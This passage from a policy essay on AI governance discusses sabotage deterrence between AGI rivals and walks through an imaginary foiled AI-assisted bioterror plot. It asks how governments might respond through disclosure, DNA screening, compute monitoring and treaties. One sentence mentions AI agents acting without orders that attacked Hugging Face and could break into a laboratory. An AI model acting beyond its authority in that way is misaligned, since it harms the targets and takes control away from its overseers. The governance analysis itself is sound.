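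The threat of sabotage could deter states from deploying AGI where fear of catastrophe alone does not. Suppose that, in the worked example, a sabotaged project also loses its investment of 10 but causes no other damage. At D = 25, deploying alone was worth only +1, so a sabotage risk of about 9 per cent would make it worse than holding back. If the AGI were worth 40 instead of 20, the risk would have to be about 63 per cent to have the same effect. Deterrence would therefore become less reliable as the value of the AGI rose.

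It is unclear whether rivals could reach such a success rate. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. A missile strike on its data centres could start a nuclear war, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China taking that risk over activity that looked harmless. They add that either might take it if the other seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. A threat to strike would then be believable mainly when the danger was already greatest.

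*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises further objections. Every relevant actor must know about the threat and believe it in advance, or someone will cross a line they did not know existed. Deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would make projects smaller and harder to find. While it lasted, each side would want AI systems that strongly favoured its own country and policed its rivals, which might make those systems more inclined to seek power. The risk of escalation does not show that deterrence is worse than doing nothing, because an unrestrained race carries that risk too.

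Accidents could also provoke retaliation. If AI agents acting without orders, like those that attacked Hugging Face, broke into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might reasonably mistake the break-in for deliberate sabotage.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They conclude that threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anybody endorses them, and that the useful task is to make those threats more stable. Their argument is persuasive about how frightened governments would behave, but it does not show that they would act carefully.

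Deterrence of this kind does not work against a private attacker who runs a leaked model on a few chips, because there is no large project to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues treat such attackers as a separate danger and would try to keep the necessary technology away from them. Deterrence also puts no inspectors in foreign data centres, so it scores 0 on the intrusiveness scale. But it might make governments more willing to accept inspectors, because a government that expected an attack on a data centre would have a selfish reason to let its rival confirm that nothing threatening was happening there.

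## A foiled AI-assisted attack, worked through step by step

We have not yet seen how governments would respond to an AI-enabled near-catastrophe, but an imaginary case can suggest where the process leading from shock to inspections would fail. Suppose police in a European country arrest four people who were preparing to release an engineered pathogen, before anyone falls ill. For months, the four had relied on help from an AI model that they had downloaded and ran on their own computers. The police found them only because an acquaintance became suspicious and called.

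Milder versions of this have already happened. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the ICCT, a counter-terrorism think tank in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. IBTimes UK's *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror' Plot To Carry Out Mass Poisoning* (2026) reports that Indian investigators have charged a doctor and two other men over an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) adds that models in British government tests had improved at biology questions but still struggled with a complete design task. The imaginary plot is worse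 than any of these because a contagious pathogen could spread far beyond the people the attackers exposed.

### What the public would learn

The government would first have to decide how much to reveal. It could not easily hide the arrests, since prosecutors would eventually have to bring charges, but it could choose to say very little about the AI model. In August 2026 Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager suspected of planning to attack a school. They said the suspect had allegedly used AI "in the potential planning of an attack", but ICCT notes that details of the case remain concealed. A statement with so little detail would not persuade another government to open its data centres.

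There are good reasons for saying so little, since details could help imitators, expose informants or prejudice a trial. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which DNA suppliers might let an order through, and a full account of the plot could remove that uncertainty. But judging by the earlier events that governments concealed, secrecy would probably end any chance of a treaty.

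A sensible compromise would be to immediately announce the plot and the model's part in it, show the evidence to experts from several countries, and publish their conclusions without describing the method of attack. This would be hard to organise in the week after the arrests, because the experts would need security clearance. The group would have to include Americans and Chinese, since those two governments would be the least likely to trust the conclusions of other countries' experts.

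How the police found the group would also matter. If a DNA supplier had reported a suspicious order, officials could say that the safeguards had worked, and the experiments on near misses suggest that many people would then feel safer. People would find it harder to feel reassured if the police had found the group through a lucky phone call.

### Whether the AI made a difference

The police would have the suspects and their computers, so they could probably establish that the group had used the model. Showing that the model made a difference would be harder. One of the four might have trained as a biologist, and the model's developer could argue that the group would have found the same help elsewhere. To test this, experts would have to compare how far people with similar training get on harmless, supervised tasks with and without the model, which could take months.

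Delay is a serious problem because attention may fade before the findings arrive. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism reported that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the New Delhi explosion of November 2025 (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*). The report came more than seven months after the attack, which is longer than governments took to adopt both nuclear accident conventions after Chernobyl.

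A 2026 essay on AI warning shots proposes eight criteria for judging whether an event would lead to effective action. It applies seven of them to cases including pandemics and cyberattacks, and omits the eighth, the availability of a response, because that depends little on the event. The essay mentions foiled biological plots only as a subject for later work, so the last column below is an extrapolation.

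| Criterion | Pandemic caused with AI | AI-driven cyberattack on infrastructure | The foiled plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Plausible | Plausible; close precedents exist | Plausible |
| Early enough to act on | Doubtful, since fighting the disease could use up the time | Possibly | Depends on how capable the model was |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if services fail | Weakly, since nobody fell ill |
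| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, since people may get used to attacks | Yes |
| Unexpected | Yes | Only if unusually severe | Doubtful |
| Attributed to AI | Weak | Fairly good | Good on use, doubtful on importance |
| Causes a backlash against AI | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Response available | Not judged | Not judged | Partly |

According to the essay, the first major problem with a pandemic is attribution. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen might carry no sign that its makers had used AI. A company that hosts a model might find the relevant conversations in its records, but it might have deleted them or prefer to hide them. Cyberattacks are easier to attribute, because the speed of an attack can reveal an AI agent and companies sometimes detect misuse of their own models. Even so, when the essay appeared, nobody had confirmed whether AI contributed to a cyberattack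 that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026.

The essay defines backlash as hostility to further AI development and predicts little of it after either kind of event. Frightened governments would want AI to speed up vaccine research after a pandemic and to defend computers after a cyberattack. The foiled plot would probably lead to the same demand for more AI. But backlash matters less for monitoring than for the essay's goal of stopping companies from building superintelligence, because voters who like AI can still want someone to check who is ordering synthetic DNA.

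A foiled plot would frighten fewer people than a pandemic, but it would leave better evidence about AI. The essay also notes that a 2021 cyberattack on an American fuel pipeline, which caused queues at petrol stations, made a much deeper impression than more sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid. This suggests that people may easily forget a plot that is foiled before it disrupts daily life.

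### Whom people would blame

Most people would blame the four attackers first, then whoever seemed to have helped them. Blaming the model's developer would lead to proposals about AI, blaming a DNA supplier would lead to rules for biotechnology, and blaming the attackers' ideology might lead only to more policing.

The model's country of origin could matter more than anything the model did. In December 2026 the best downloadable model was Chinese. If the group had used it, many American politicians would blame Beijing and propose a ban on Chinese models, and the Chinese government would have good reason to dispute the evidence. If the model were American, the roles would be reversed. Either way, the two governments whose agreement matters most would start by arguing over who was responsible.

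Some campaigners advise preparing an explanation and a proposal in advance because they think the public settles on an interpretation within two or three days. That figure is probably too precise, but anyone who spends the first week writing a proposal will be competing with people who already have one.

### What governments could monitor

Three kinds of monitoring would come up at once, and they would have done very different amounts to stop this group.

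| What to monitor | Could it have stopped the plot? | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
| Gene synthesis orders | Possibly, if every supplier took part | Small suppliers over cost, researchers over delays |
| Large computing sites | No, though it could limit later models | The American and Chinese governments, their armed forces, AI companies |
| Access to models | Only through checks before the developer published the model | Developers of downloadable models, and the universities and poorer countries that use them |

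Screening of gene synthesis orders has advanced furthest. On 5 November 2026 the United States announced that scientists with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check their customers and orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, quotes biosecurity experts who welcomed the policy as a real improvement. They also complained that it covers only federally funded researchers in one country and that the agency in charge may not get enough money.

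NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the legal text needed to extend screening rules beyond federal grantees to everyone else in the United States already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes support from both American parties and the industry, and parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the United States. The text is the sort of ready solution that Kingdon described, and a foiled biological plot might well be enough to get it through Congress.

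It would not let foreign governments see what American suppliers do, though, so it would score 0 on the intrusiveness scale. A treaty could raise that to level 3 by letting inspectors send test orders to declared suppliers. Monrad and colleagues already include realistic tests in their goals for 2030, when they want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers. Even if that target is met, up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen both.

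Large computing sites are easier to find. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Those two governments could therefore open roughly four fifths of it to inspection. But the group in this case needed only a few chips, and opponents would rightly say that inspecting data centres would not have stopped them. Supporters would have to base their case on the risks from the next model, which is harder to do with a frightened public.

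The most likely result is national screening laws within months, perhaps followed by a Security Council resolution, modelled on Resolution 1540, requiring every state to pass such a law. That would reach level 2 and could save many lives, but it would barely affect AI development.

### Five months against three

The two nuclear accident conventions of 1986, the fastest treaties in the comparison, took five months. Downloadable models are improving faster than that.

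Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long ago the best publicly available closed model reached the best downloadable model's current score. On 3 December 2026 that gap was 93 days. It had been 64 days a month earlier, when the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out, and roughly two to six months for several other major releases. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

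Suppose the arrests had taken place on 3 December. If the gap stayed at 93 days, anyone could download a model as good as that day's best public ones by early March 2027. A treaty negotiated as quickly as the 1986 conventions would be ready in early May, about two months too late. If the gap were instead as long as the one for cybersecurity, negotiators would finish a month or two before the models became available. But the first of the 1986 conventions took another month to come into force, and a similar delay would use up most of that margin.

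These figures measure general ability and hacking, so the gap for dangerous biology could be longer or shorter. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, a government that tested those models would get its warning sooner. A model that is some months behind can still do harm. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the downloadable model GLM 5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

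Agreements more intrusive than the 1986 conventions took years, and in that time training a given capability would come to require much less compute. The next table starts with a model that takes 10,000 chips to train and applies the slowest and fastest rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, which reduce the compute needed threefold and sixtyfold each year.

| If talks took as long as those for | Months | Level | Chips needed by then, slow rate | Chips needed by then, fast rate |
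|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nuclear accident conventions | 5 | 1 | About 6,300 | About 1,800 |
| The INF Treaty | 49 | 3 | About 110 | 1 |
| The Additional Protocol | 70 | 4 | About 17 | 1 |

Inspectors could find a building with 6,300 chips but would have little chance of finding every room with 17. Nobody knows whether either rate will continue, but even the slower one would make an agreement modelled on the Additional Protocol obsolete around the time governments approved it.

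### The point of no return

Barnett describes four ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Chips could spread too widely to track. Limits on training could stop working if developers needed less computing power or learned to spread a training run across many small sites. Somebody could build or release a catastrophically dangerous model. Or politics could stop governments from acting, for example because the economy had come to depend on AI or companies had lobbied successfully against limits.

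The paper also rates how reversible each change would be. It rates states' refusal to accept verification, the influence of AI companies and weak enforcement as reversible, but algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A near miss might therefore remove some political obstacles, but it could not make people forget an algorithm or delete every downloaded copy of a model.

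The model in the imaginary plot could have passed the point of no return well before the arrests. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to build another that could, or become capable of either after modification. If this model could have taken four amateurs most of the way to causing a pandemic, it would qualify. Anyone could have copied it from the day its developer published it, and even the largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

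The most useful warning would therefore come from a model that had helped the group a little but left them far short of a weapon, because governments could then act before a better model appeared. But sceptics could easily dismiss such a plot, and one serious enough to convince them would probably mean that the dangerous model was already in circulation. Even then, governments would have other defences, such as DNA screening, vaccines and ordinary police work. Barnett's point of no return concerns control over AI, and an attacker needs more than AI.

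Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can say before training what a model will be able to do. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, at what the paper describes as a relatively small cost. A shock could make matters worse, because states that expected a ban might stockpile chips during the talks.

### Responses that could make things worse

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists four dangers: misuse, loss of control over AI, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. A badly chosen response to the plot could reduce the danger of misuse but increase the other three.

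- Racing faster. Officials could argue that only better AI can protect people against AI-designed diseases. There is something to this, since better models may well speed up vaccine development. But those models could also help the next attackers once somebody published an equivalent, and a rival government would see only the acceleration.
- Military control. A government might move its most capable models into secret programmes, where attackers could less easily get at them. Foreign inspectors would find it harder too. Barnett expects states that keep inspectors out of military data centres to be just as protective of classified research.
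- Domestic surveillance alone. Watching citizens' purchases and conversations with chatbots requires no negotiation with anyone, which makes it tempting, as it was after September 2001. It would do nothing about a similar group in another country.
- A ban on the wrong thing. Parliament might outlaw the model the group used, or all models from the country that made it. Criminals would keep their copies, honest researchers would lose a tool, and an equally capable model might appear within weeks.

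Companies might also respond too narrowly. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticizes AI developers for usually retraining a model until an unwanted behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Even that remedy would fail with a downloadable model, because the old version would stay in circulation.

A useful test of any proposal is whether it would have stopped these four people and whether it would stop four others abroad. Domestic surveillance might have stopped these four, but hardly any measure would stop a group abroad without some international agreement.

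### What governments could prepare

The timing figures suggest that governments would need to do most of the work before the arrests. They could start by agreeing on triggers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommends "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to have specific protections in place if its AI reaches a certain ability. People who disagree about whether the danger is near can still agree on what to do if it arrives. Governments could likewise promise that if an expert panel finds that a model substantially helped an attempt at mass killing, they will stop developers from publishing equally capable models for six months while governments negotiate.

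The weakness is deciding when the condition has been met. As with the convention on nuclear accidents, a trigger that the accused government controls would be nearly useless. The panel's members, rules and access to evidence would have to be settled beforehand.

Draft texts are easier to prepare. The training limits in Barnett's plan come from an international agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, so negotiators would already have a draft to work from. No government has adopted it, and specialists have hardly begun the work of making it acceptable. The IAEA's guidelines from the mid-1980s also seemed unimportant before the Chernobyl accident.

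Incident reporting could show governments how often plots like this one occur. Barnett would require AI developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and would protect employees who speak out. Employees need this protection because the companies with the best evidence of a near miss have the most to lose from publishing it. But the developer of a downloadable model may never learn how people use it, so police would have to report incidents too.

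Bostrom's suggestion to build monitoring powers in advance and keep them unused is the most ambitious and the most dangerous. It would save years after a shock, but also give every future government tools it could turn on journalists or the opposition. The bulk collection of American phone records shows how long a secret emergency power can last. It would help to aim the powers at chips and DNA orders instead of people, require more than one government to agree before anyone uses them, announce each use, and have the powers expire unless legislators renew them.

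Powers that nobody uses can also become hard to use, as the IAEA's right to special inspections did before 1991. Since 1997, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand an inspection of any site in another member country, but none had done so by 2025. Regular practice inspections at sites under no suspicion might keep such a right usable.

Some monitoring would have to run from the start. Barnett wants new AI chips to contain a tamper-resistant device that reports their location, and that the owner cannot switch off, because the reports would be unreliable if somebody could disable it. According to Bogaart and colleagues, additions to AI computing capacity are doubling every nine months. If that continues, today's chips will make up only about a quarter of the total in eighteen months. A rule for new chips would therefore soon cover most of the world's capacity, but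 the older chips would still be enough to run a dangerous model.

Barnett would also keep chip manufacturing concentrated and have small buyers rent computing power instead of owning chips. Small countries could reasonably object that this would make them dependent on a handful of American and Chinese companies.

### Whether persuasion could be enough

Another 2026 essay argues that governments could act on AI before it has killed people. Its author has seen concern about AI grow for more than fifteen years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. The author thinks most people are inattentive or misinformed, which campaigners can correct, and that job losses alone might create the political will. The essay's main argument is that politicians could survive most of the disasters they usually neglect and respond afterwards, but a single AI incident could kill them too. Once they understand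 this, they should take AI as seriously as a possible war.

The essay's best comparison is with nuclear weapons. It is right that governments understood the weapons' power before anyone had detonated one, but they used that knowledge to build the bomb, and scientists' early proposals for international control had no effect until after Hiroshima.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is better evidence. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed that each could send observers to any part of Antarctica at any time, which is level 4. No disaster had prompted them, but they also had no weapons there to hide. The treaty shows that governments can accept intrusive inspection without a shock when they have little to lose, but they would have a great deal to lose from AI inspections.

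One reader of the essay replied that people form many of their beliefs emotionally and need something vivid, even if it isn't real. Realistic fiction might be enough, such as *The Day After*, the film that left President Reagan very depressed. Persuasion and shocks can also work together, because a public that already understands the danger is more likely to see a foiled plot as a warning.

Some people worried about AI openly hope for a deadly warning shot. The same essay objects to this on ethical grounds, asking readers to imagine telling the public that experts knew of the danger but thought people too stupid to understand it until some of them had died. A person who hopes for a disaster may also become less eager to prevent one, or quicker to exaggerate a minor incident.

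Nobody can arrange for an attack to fail, so hoping for a foiled one is less innocent than it sounds. Police might even have to choose whether to let a plot run longer, which would produce better evidence that AI mattered but put people at risk without their consent. Researchers can get some of that evidence from supervised demonstrations, which would frighten fewer people and put nobody in danger.
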